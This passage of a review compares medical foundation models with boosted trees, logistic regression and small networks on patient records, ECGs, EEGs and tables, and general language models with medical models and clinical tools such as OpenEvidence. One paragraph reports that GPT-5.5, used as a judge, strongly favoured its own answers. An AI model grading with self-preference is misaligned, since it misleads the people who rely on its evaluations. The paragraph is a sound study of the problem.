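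A larger model is not reliably better. Isztl and colleagues found no significant relation between parameter count and accuracy on any of their four tasks, and DINOv2-small, nearly as large as SwinV2-tiny, scored 6 points lower on macular oedema. On video, the general V-JEPA encoder scored 82.4 at recognising the phases of prostate removal with its weights frozen. LemonFM, a surgical model for still images with a tenth of the parameters, scored 75.4 even with part of it unfrozen. Size may explain some of that gap, but V-JEPA also processes motion, which a still-image model can't do no matter how many operations it was trained on.

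## Do foundation models beat simpler methods on patient records, ECGs and EEGs?

Foundation models beat simpler methods on patient records mainly when few patients have had the outcome being predicted. Boosted trees or logistic regression catch up on some tasks, in one case with little more than a hundred labels. On ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), the best pretrained models need fewer labels than even a strong small network, but they don't beat it on every task. On EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), the benefit of pretraining grows as labels are added, whereas it usually shrinks.

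### Records come with ready-made features

A hospital record is a list of dated events, mostly codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. It has many gaps, which can be informative. For example, doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so a missing result suggests that they didn't suspect one.

Analysts can get useful features from a patient record just by counting its codes, because a single code, such as one for heart failure, is meaningful on its own, unlike a single pixel of an X-ray. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each patient's entries in each category, separately for the past year and all earlier years. They then trained boosted trees on the resulting 776 counts per patient. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features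 into a probability, is even simpler than boosted trees.

Labels are different too. A computer can read from the record whether a patient returned to the hospital within 30 days, so nobody has to pay an expert to label it. The usual shortage is of patients who had the outcome, especially at a small hospital or for a rare disease.

### Learning to predict the next event

Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, released a public set of patient records and a foundation model, CLMBR-T-base. The model has 141 million parameters and learned from the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's history, much as GPT learns to predict the next word. Given codes for type 2 diabetes, metformin and a glucose test, for example, it assigns a probability to each of 65,536 codes that could come next. For each task, the researchers kept the model's parameters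 fixed, used it to convert each patient's history into 768 numbers and trained a logistic regression on those numbers.

One study compared a pretrained model with boosted trees on 15 tasks, using records from 6,739 patients. Each method received k positive and k negative training examples, plus the same number again for choosing settings. Up to k = 64, or 128 training labels, the pretrained model had the higher average AUROC in all four groups of tasks. With more labels, the trees overtook it at predicting new diagnoses in the coming year. The pretrained model mostly stayed ahead on the other three groups (hospital stays, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings), though its lead shrank as labels increased.

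Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. Training a model to predict the next code may not prepare it well to predict events a year away. Some diseases may also have a few telltale codes, which tree-based models can pick out directly.

The reversal depends partly on one task with few patients. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists the scores with all the training data. Over six new diagnoses, the pretrained model averages an AUROC of 0.707, boosted trees 0.719 and logistic regression 0.749. But the test set has only 13 patients with coeliac disease, and on that task the pretrained model scores 0.557 against the trees' 0.723. Without coeliac disease, the averages become 0.737, 0.718 and 0.747, so the pretrained model beats the trees and narrowly trails logistic regression. On hospital stays, the pretrained model leads with 0.824, followed by trees at 0.774 and logistic regression at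 0.719. Because the better simple method varies by task, a team that tries only one could easily pick the weaker one.

Better counting can also change the result. Gao and colleagues retested eight of these outcomes with their 776 counts and kept one label per patient. With each patient's earliest label, count-based models had the best AUROC on five outcomes, and a method using language models did best on the other three. CLMBR did best on none, although its developers had found that it beat tree-based models on hospital stays. The change in labels may explain some of this, since it also changed the test set.

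### 128 labels against the whole dataset

In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested the same pretrained model on records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and from MIMIC-IV, a public set of emergency and intensive care records from Boston. They continued its pretraining on each site's own unlabelled records, then trained a logistic regression for each of eight outcomes. With 128 labels, the adapted model matched the average AUROC of boosted trees trained on all the data. The Toronto training set had about 26,600 admissions, so taken literally, this is about a 200-fold reduction in labels.

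That figure overstates the foundation model's advantage for two reasons. First, half of the 128 examples were positive, but positive cases are rare. About 0.6% of the Toronto patients died in hospital, so collecting 64 deaths would take over 11,000 admissions. The whole training set contained only about 64 cases of dangerously low sodium. Second, Guo and colleagues kept the full validation set, about 5,700 admissions in Toronto. Counting those labels for both models would cut the multiplier from 200 to between 5 and 6, although choosing one setting for a logistic regression shouldn't need nearly that many.

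Their results with all the training data may be more useful. The table lists the Toronto outcomes in order of how many of the 37,960 patients had them.

| Outcome | Patients with it | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, adapted foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of a week or more | 6,115 | 0.866 | 0.839 |
| Return within 30 days | 2,275 | 0.783 | 0.804 |
| Severe anaemia | 1,073 | 0.919 | 0.946 |
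| Low platelets | 726 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| Low blood sugar | 459 | 0.880 | 0.918 |
| High potassium | 352 | 0.749 | 0.822 |
| Death in hospital | 216 | 0.893 | 0.957 |
| Low sodium | 92 | 0.783 | 0.957 |

The foundation model's lead grows almost steadily as positive cases become rarer, and the trees win only on the most common outcome. If the tasks were otherwise alike, the two methods would perform equally well somewhere between 1,600 and 4,300 positive training cases. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the low-sodium test set had only about 14 positives. Still, the pattern suggests that a hospital choosing between the methods should first consider how many positive cases it has, and only then its total number of labels.

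### Six newer models at Columbia

The largest recent test is *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025), from Columbia University. The researchers pretrained six models, each with about 120 million parameters, on the hospital's records of 6.7 million patients. They then froze these models and compared them with the best of four conventional models on 14 tasks, using 100 to 100,000 labels. The conventional models combined one of two ways of counting events with either logistic regression or boosted trees.

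With few labels, the best foundation model for each task beat the best conventional one, except on rare conditions. More labels often narrowed the gap. MOTOR, the strongest foundation model overall, beat the conventional models by an average of 0.06 AUROC in the small-data setting (0.69 against 0.63) and 0.03 with the largest training sets (0.79 against 0.76). With the largest training sets, four of the other five foundation models did slightly or clearly worse on average than the conventional models, and the fifth tied with them.

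MOTOR is trained to predict how long it will be until each of about 8,000 codes appears, whereas its closest rival, CEHR-GPT, is trained to predict the next code. CEHR-GPT was better at predicting a long hospital stay (0.870 against 0.853), while MOTOR was better at predicting hypertension (0.774 against 0.714) and heart attacks (0.845 against 0.809). This fits the suggestion that next-code prediction prepares a model poorly for distant events, but MOTOR's advantage may also come from laboratory results, which CEHR-GPT doesn't use.

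For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the conventional models scored 0.720, compared with 0.650 for the best foundation model. For ischaemic stroke, the conventional models led by only 0.006. Fewer than 1% of the patients had either condition, and Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that pretraining discards details relevant to so few people. Full fine-tuning did not reliably close the gaps, even with 100,000 labels, so freezing the encoder can't fully explain them.

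This seems to contradict the Toronto results, where the foundation model did best on rare outcomes. The difference may be because low sodium, though rare, has common warning signs (kidney disease, certain drugs, earlier blood tests) that appear often in the pretraining data. The warning signs of a rare leukaemia may be rarer. No explanation fits the coeliac disease results well. It was CLMBR's worst diagnosis at Stanford, yet at Columbia MOTOR scored 0.789 on it and the conventional models 0.581.

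Foundation models were less well calibrated when labels were few. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them will have the outcome. In the small-data setting, the average calibration error was 0.08 for the foundation model MOTOR and 0.04 for the conventional models. A hospital that needs actual risks, not just a ranking of patients, would therefore have to check MOTOR's output and perhaps correct it.

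Building features for the conventional models and fitting those models took 11 days of computing. MOTOR took 1.5 days to pretrain and 0.3 days to adapt to all the tasks, on a server with four high-end graphics chips. When a hospital has many outcomes to predict, sharing one encoder can save computing as well as labels.

Foundation models can also give earlier warning than simpler methods. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), MOTOR predicted many cancers, including lung and pancreatic cancer, better three years ahead than boosted trees did one year ahead. CEHR-GPT's three-year predictions were about as good as the trees' one-year predictions.

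### Asking a language model for a risk

A hospital could instead write the record out as text and ask a general language model how likely the patient is to be readmitted. It would first have to translate the medical codes into words, because *EHR-R1* (2025) notes that language models have difficulty interpreting raw codes. The model also has no information about how often similar patients return to that hospital, which tree-based models learn from the training data.

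ClinicalBench, a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues, is the best-known test of this approach. Gao and colleagues cite it as evidence that a single prompted language model doesn't reliably beat conventional models built on counts. The models it tested are now old, so we can't infer much from it about the strongest current ones.

Gao and colleagues got better results by using the language model only to write a summary. Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B condensed each record, and a small text encoder trained on labelled patients predicted the outcome from the summary. This method had the best AUROC on three of the eight outcomes. In one example, Qwen rated a 66-year-old with a blocked and inflamed bile duct as having a "moderate" risk of pancreatic cancer, with a score of 0.5. About 4% of the labels for that task are positive. Only labelled data can show whether 0.5 is high or low for such a patient,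 and the text encoder learns from those data.

Further training a language model on patient records improves its predictions, but it still needs labels. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the next event in a patient's record. With 1,000 labels, its C-index (the chance of correctly ranking which of two patients has the event sooner, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.581, against 0.527 for a general language model of the same size. With 20,000 labels, the scores were 0.810 and 0.801. The gain was larger with 1,000 labels, but both models were then little better than guessing.

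### TabPFN learns from tables that never existed

Many clinical datasets are simpler than a full patient record, with one row per patient and a few dozen columns. Hollmann and colleagues developed TabPFN, a foundation model for such tables that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. They pretrained it entirely on millions of artificial tables, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns to the outcome. They withheld the outcomes of some rows and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the table.

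To use it, a hospital feeds in its labelled patients together with the new patient, and the network gives a probability in a single pass. Its weights don't change. The labelled rows play the part that examples in a prompt play for a language model, so the method still needs labels. In effect, the network averages over all the rules that could have produced the table:

risk = sum over rules of (probability of the rule, given the table) × (risk under that rule)

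Suppose there are only two possible rules: either a high lactate level means an 80% risk of death, or lactate is irrelevant and the risk is 40%. If the labelled patients make the lactate rule three times as likely as the other, the predicted risk for a patient with high lactate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. With few patients, many rules remain plausible, and averaging over them keeps predictions moderate, which protects against overfitting. With thousands of patients, one rule fits clearly enough that boosted trees can find it too.

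*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the current version, TabPFN-3, with two kinds of boosted trees. The scores appear to be AUROCs, and the table shows only the better tree model.

| Clinical table | Boosted trees | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
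| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The usual public versions of the top three tables have fewer than 1,000 patients each, and SUPPORT2 has about 9,000. MIMIC and eICU come from far larger databases. This suggests a crossover at very roughly 10,000 patients, which was also the size limit of the earlier TabPFN v2. TabPFN-3 accepts up to a million rows, but evidently doesn't always use them well. The trees' leads on the two intensive care tables are several times the variation between runs, while TabPFN's leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than that variation. Intensive care data are also messier, so size may not be the only cause. Repeating the comparison with only 500 MIMIC patients would separate the effect of size from that of messiness.

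TabPFN doesn't always beat boosted trees on small tables either. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), the unmodified TabPFN averages an AUROC of 0.97 on ten tables used to classify tissue samples by organ. CatBoost, another version of boosted trees, also averages 0.97, and logistic regression averages 0.91. On a small heart scan dataset, TabPFN does better on one version (0.852 against 0.844) and CatBoost does better on the other (0.950 against 0.935).

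TabPFN is nevertheless popular in medicine. The developers' report *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) counts 51 published uses in health and the life sciences, more than in any other field, and attributes this partly to scarce data. Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the count is weak evidence of how often the model beats trees.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) also ranks TabPFN highly, but mainly for its design features rather than its accuracy. It rates 45 models for healthcare uses such as screening for iron deficiency, with TabPFN 2.5 and a similar model, TabICL, tied for first place. The ratings start at 10 and lose points for missing features, such as a way of handling incomplete data. Nobody ran the models on patient data for this comparison, so it can't show how many labels they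 need.

### ECGs and a very small rival

An ECG is more like an image than a patient record, because no single voltage means much by itself and counting voltages doesn't help. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained models with S4, a network of only 2.2 million parameters trained from scratch. S4 moves along the signal and updates a running summary at every step.

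They measured the saving in labels on EchoNext, where a model predicts from an ECG what an ultrasound of the heart would show. They shrank the validation set along with the training set, which few studies do, and fully fine-tuned three of the pretrained models. For training sets of 250 to 1,000 ECGs, the savings over S4 were as follows.

| Pretrained model | Parameters | Labels needed, as a share of S4's | Multiplier |
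|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 87.2 million | 11–42% | 2.4–9 |
| ECG-CPC | 3.8 million | 21–40% | 2.5–4.8 |
| ECGFounder | 33.8 million | 30–62% | 1.6–3.3 |

The paper's headline figure, that the foundation models need 3.3 to 9 times less labelled data, uses the best result for each model. Even the low end is a real reduction against a baseline as strong as S4. All three models outperformed S4 at every training-set size tested, probably in part because full fine-tuning lets the encoder keep improving as labels are added.

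A ninefold saving in labels reflects a modest difference in accuracy. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) fitted learning curves to five pretraining methods on the same task, and for most of them the error (1 minus AUROC) shrank roughly as n^−0.1, where n is the number of labels. At that rate, using nine times as many labels cuts the error by only about a fifth, about the same as raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. That improvement could still matter to patients, and it is the more useful figure for a hospital that can't collect nine times as many ECGs.

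Results on other tasks were mixed. Three pretrained models often beat S4 at reading adult ECGs, the task closest to most of the pretraining. None significantly beat it at predicting deterioration, death or admission to intensive care. The best pretrained model only tied with S4 at predicting heart-related diagnoses on discharge. An ECG may not contain much more information about these outcomes than S4 already extracts.

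ECG-JEPA's pretraining recordings also came from three collections that reappear in the adult reading tasks, which may have given it an advantage there. EchoNext wasn't in the listed pretraining data of any of the three models, so the label savings don't have this problem. But Al-Masud and colleagues developed ECG-CPC themselves, so its good results need confirmation from another team.

A standard convolutional network trained from scratch usually ranked at least four places below S4, so a benchmark with only that network as a baseline would have made most of the foundation models look like clear winners. In *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), for example, fine-tuned ECG-JEPA scores an AUROC of 0.923 on the public PTB-XL collection, against 0.891 to 0.913 for four networks trained without pretraining. Al-Masud and colleagues report 0.941 for S4 on PTB-XL, although the two studies may have used different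 sets of diagnoses.

A model's design mattered more than its size. ECG-CPC, pretrained for three weeks on a single GPU, led five of the seven task groups, though it has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the largest models. It uses the same kind of network as S4. On EchoNext, ECG-JEPA beat ECG-CPC with fewer than about 1,000 labels but did worse with more.

### EEGs, where the gain grows with labels

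EEGs vary more than ECGs because people's brain signals differ and laboratories place different numbers of electrodes in different positions. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks, such as detecting sleep stages or identifying which hand a person imagines moving. It left out results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. When all the labels were used, foundation models ranked above the supervised networks on most tasks. The rankings don't show how large the leads were.

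For ten of the models, the researchers also compared full fine-tuning with training the same network from scratch, using 2% to 100% of the labels. Pretraining added an average of 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 with all of them. In medical images and patient records, by contrast, the gain usually shrinks as labels are added.

Chen and colleagues think a model needs a fair number of labels before it can apply its pretrained features to a task. Alternatively, both versions may do little better than guessing with 2% of the labels, and so score about the same. And if the full datasets are still small for networks of this size, even 100% of the labels may be within the range where pretraining helps most. Plotting performance against the actual number of labelled people, and adding a linear probe at each size, would help to distinguish these explanations.

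The researchers also conclude that pretrained models can beat supervised ones when labels are limited. Their evidence is that pretrained networks were ahead early in training, which doesn't show that they would be ahead with few labels. A result of 0.4 points is a weak basis for choosing a foundation model in order to use fewer labels.

More pretraining data did help. Chen and colleagues pretrained the model REVE-base on different amounts of EEG, from 600 to 30,000 hours. With 30,000 hours, its average score was 6.7 points higher than with 600 when training and test recordings came from the same people, and 4.2 points higher when they came from different people. More parameters did not reliably help, and REVE-base beat its larger version.

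For a clinic with few recordings, the obvious alternative to a foundation model is a compact network such as EEGNet, which has between 1,600 and 9,400 parameters in *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026), compared with 5.8 to 253 million for the foundation models in that study. *EEG-FM-Audit* warns that papers often leave out how, or whether, they tuned their small baselines, which can make foundation models look better than they are. Chen and colleagues included EEGNet in their rankings with all the labels, but their experiment with fewer labels compared each foundation model only with the same model without pretraining. The amount of labelled data at which a well-tuned compact network and a foundation model perform equally well on EEGs is therefore still unknown.

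## Do general language models beat medical ones on clinical text?

Training a general language model further on medical text has usually failed to make it better at medicine. Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite results on whether general models beat the commercial AI tools that doctors use. Small models fine-tuned on labelled clinical notes easily beat the general models of 2023 at extracting facts from notes, but the number of labels they need to beat general models rises steeply as those models improve.

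People often confuse these comparisons, partly because "medical" means something different in each. A medical model can be one with extra training on medical text, a product that searches medical journals, or a small network fine-tuned on labelled notes.

### Extra training on medical text

Developers usually build a medical language model by taking an open general model such as Llama and continuing its next-word training on medical text, often articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers. They have typically reported better scores on medical exam questions as a result. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared each of ten such models with the exact general model it started from, so the medical training was the only difference within each pair.

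Earlier comparisons were often unfair. One team fine-tuned its medical model on exam questions, then compared its score with that of a rival that had only been prompted. Many teams used the same prompt for every model, although scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording and examples. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model. They also resampled the test questions to check whether each difference in scores could be due to chance, and counted it as a tie if so.

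The table shows how often the medical version did better or worse than the general one when the prompt contained three examples. The first row comes from an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024), which covered seven pairs of language models.

| Questions | Medical version better | Tie | Medical version worse |
|---|---|---|---|
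| Exam-style | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| About real clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

On clinical notes, the medical training hurt performance about twice as often as it helped. After both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same labelled questions, the medical versions led by an average of 1.6 points on exam-style questions but had no significant lead on notes. A hospital with labelled notes therefore had little to gain from starting with the medical version.

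Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned much of the material, and may have been trained on the same articles. PubMed articles are also poor preparation for clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. This explains the lack of improvement but not the losses. The extra training may have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions and learn from examples in the prompt, which would hurt most when the models aren't fine-tuned afterwards.

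The ten models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It also rests on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, compared multiple-choice with free-text answers. Across 23 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.95 on questions about the content of the notes, although every model scored lower in free text. But the models range from a small clinical one to the leading commercial ones, and almost any two tests would rank such a mixed group similarly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that multiple choice can detect a small difference between a medical model and the general model it was built from.

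### Why MedGemma gained more

Google's MedGemma is the best-known recent exception. The MedGemma Technical Report compares it with Gemma 3, the general model Google built it from, on data from sources not used in MedGemma's training. MedGemma did 2.6 to 10% better on questions about medical images, 15.5 to 18.1% better at identifying findings on chest X-rays, and 10.8% better on agentic tasks, in which a model works through a case in several steps.

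Two of these three gains involve images, so they only weakly contradict the results on text. General language models are trained on a great deal of medical writing from the web, but probably on far fewer chest X-rays.

Jeong and colleagues also tested two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, and neither consistently beat its base model, so images can't be the whole explanation. Those two learned mainly from pictures in journal articles and textbooks, while Google used large collections of clinical images, which are closer to the images in the tests. Google itself also ran the comparison with Gemma 3, and an outside team that tuned the prompts for each model might find smaller gains.

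Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes MedGemma's published scores as a baseline that developers can improve by fine-tuning, and recommends using its image encoder, MedSigLIP, alone for image tasks that don't involve writing text. According to Google Research's *MedGemma*, a fine-tuned version with 4 billion parameters achieved the best published result at writing chest X-ray reports, with a RadGraph F1 of 30.3 out of 100. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings and their locations in the model's report match those in the radiologist's. The score is well below 100 partly because the model makes mistakes and partly because two correct reports can mention different things.

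### General models ahead of the doctors' tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both use language models to answer doctors' questions. OpenEvidence, a free search engine, draws on medical journals, while UpToDate Expert AI draws on UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. Comparing these tools with general models therefore mostly tests the search, the sources and the style of the answers.

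*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from two public tests. MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, developed by OpenAI, has realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The general models did better on both tests.

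*Nature Medicine* published the final version on June 12, 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows how much the study changed before publication. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, its only grader (GPT-4.1) and one of the leading models being tested. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models, but these were the same three general models they were testing.

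They also ran a test that used neither OpenAI's benchmark nor AI graders. They took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three physicians rated each answer, for 1,800 ratings in total.

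| System | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, but 100 questions are too few to detect rare problems. A system that gave no harmful answers to 100 questions could still give them 3% of the time.

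Google AI Overview (fourth row of the table), the automatic summary above Google's search results, isn't a medical product, yet it scored about the same as the clinical tools. The physicians may therefore have been marking down brief answers assembled from search results, whether or not they came from a medical product.

OpenEvidence scored 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a simple average of the four criteria, it averaged 3.37 on the other three. Clarity could then explain most of its gap with GPT-5.2 and Claude. Gemini, however, would still have led on the other three criteria, with an average of at least 3.49 even if it had scored a perfect 4 for clarity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed for *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), expected general models to do better in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational.

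### The objections

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study, arguing that the general models could have trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. This is a serious problem for those two tests but not for the hospital's 100 questions, which the researchers have not published in full. UpToDate objected that without the full set of questions the sample is impossible to reproduce, and that the ratings had no rigorous reference standard. Publishing all the questions would address the reproducibility problem but would also let the next generation of models train on them.

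OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked to use its system to power their hospital's own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required.

The researchers typed questions into the clinical tools by hand, through a web browser, and queried the general models through APIs. The clinical tools' hidden instructions and length limits may have affected their answers, although doctors use the tools under the same conditions.

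Another reason for doubt is that the published paper probably compared new general models with MedQA answers the tools had given months earlier. It replaced all of the preprint's general models with newer ones, but both tools' MedQA scores stayed exactly the same.

### OpenEvidence ahead of the general models

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence. 149 physicians saw pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, without the systems' names, and chose the better answer in each pair.

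The table shows each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. A system that won 40% of the time, lost 15% and tied the rest would score 25.

| System | Accuracy | Usefulness in care | Quality of sources | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 |
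| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 |

Many of the differences were small. When Feng and colleagues counted only the cases where a physician called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from 24.7 to 9.6, though it was still the only system to score significantly above zero.

OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers has ties to the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. They preferred its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among physicians without accounts, so familiarity can explain only part of the lead.

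The ratings were fairly noisy. Two physicians comparing the same pair of answers agreed 74 to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues counted ratings one step apart on a five-step scale as agreement. By that standard, two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was for the quality of its sources, even though the physicians behind the figures in the table couldn't see citations, only the answers' text, which sometimes named a guideline. This suggests that a good overall impression raised the scores on every criterion.

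Answer length also affected the scores. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its accuracy score was about 2, not significantly different from zero. A prompt asking for more detail might have closed much of its gap, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to tune the prompts. OpenEvidence, however, scored 17 on accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

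### Why the two studies disagree

The real questions in each study came from the same kind of product that did best in it. Clinicians may well bring different problems to a general chatbot than to a medical search engine. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is good for looking up a drug dose, while a general model is better for a second opinion on a difficult case.

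Both studies used HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain why their results differ. On HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues' AI graders rated the general models higher, while the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points on accuracy. The two studies may have drawn different questions from it, and both kinds of model had newer versions by June 2026, but the difference in graders is an obvious possible cause.

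Feng and colleagues tested this by having the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.47 across the criteria for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three into a panel gave −0.07. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping one neighbouring pair changes tau by a third. The AI judges also mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Self-preference is therefore a danger when AI models grade each other, but it probably doesn't fully explain the HealthBench results, where the graders also had written criteria.

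A third comparison favoured a different clinical tool. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports the July 2026 results of NOHARM, a benchmark by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network. They ran 1,100 real clinical cases through several systems and collected about 13,000 physician annotations to score the potential for harm. Doximity Ask, an assistant from a professional network for physicians, came first, ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence disputes Doximity's score, and its chief executive complained of "re-tests".

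Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. A doctor can look up a doubtful statement in an answer, but may not notice that the answer leaves out a test or warning. A system can therefore seem reliable in daily use and still be unsafe, and a benchmark that checks only whether statements are true will miss most of the harmful errors.

The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of clinical tools and general models. The leads are modest and change with the questions and the graders, and new versions come out faster than journals can publish. A hospital choosing between them would learn more from having its doctors compare answers to a few hundred of their own questions, without knowing which system wrote which answer.

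### A perfect score on MedQA

MedQA can no longer help readers choose between general and medical models, because the best of both now answer almost every question correctly. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new medical model, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on the test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly (TechTarget, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). Among general models, Claude Fable 5 missed two questions (99.7%), Gemini 3.7 Flash missed five (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six (99.1%).

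A model that makes no errors in 660 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.45%, so the test can't separate Darwin from Claude. It also can't show whether medical specialisation helps, since general models get nearly everything right too. Harder tests leave more room for models to differ. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. Darwin beat the same three general models on all of these, but OpenEvidence ran the tests itself.

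Few doctors can use Darwin, which is open only to institutional partners and researchers. OpenEvidence's platform defaults to another model, Osler, which answers in under five seconds. A company's product can score well below its best laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam with an earlier model. But when Vishwanath and colleagues tested the public tool on MedQA's exam-style questions, it scored 89.6%.

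### Pulling facts out of notes

Much of what hospitals need from clinical text is more routine than answers to doctors' questions. They may need to find every patient who smokes, or every discharge summary with a request for a follow-up scan. The answer is already in the note, unlike in risk prediction, where a general model lacks information on how often similar patients fall ill. For such searches, a hospital can prompt a large general model or fine-tune a small text encoder of the kind described earlier.

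*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared these approaches on three tasks. In MedNLI, a model decides whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's note, contradicts it or does neither. In RadQA, it finds the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report. In CLIP, it picks out the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a laboratory test. Clinical models with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on the labelled data, substantially outperformed a prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers had tried 10 to 20 prompts for GPT-3, and the result held even when they limited the labelled data.

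The researchers also tested whether pretraining on clinical notes helps when every model gets the same fine-tuning. They trained versions of T5, a general language model from Google, on hospital notes alone.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MedNLI, accuracy | RadQA, F1 | CLIP, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | Mostly general | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Clinical notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
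| T5-Large | 770 million | Mostly general | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Clinical notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Mostly general | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |

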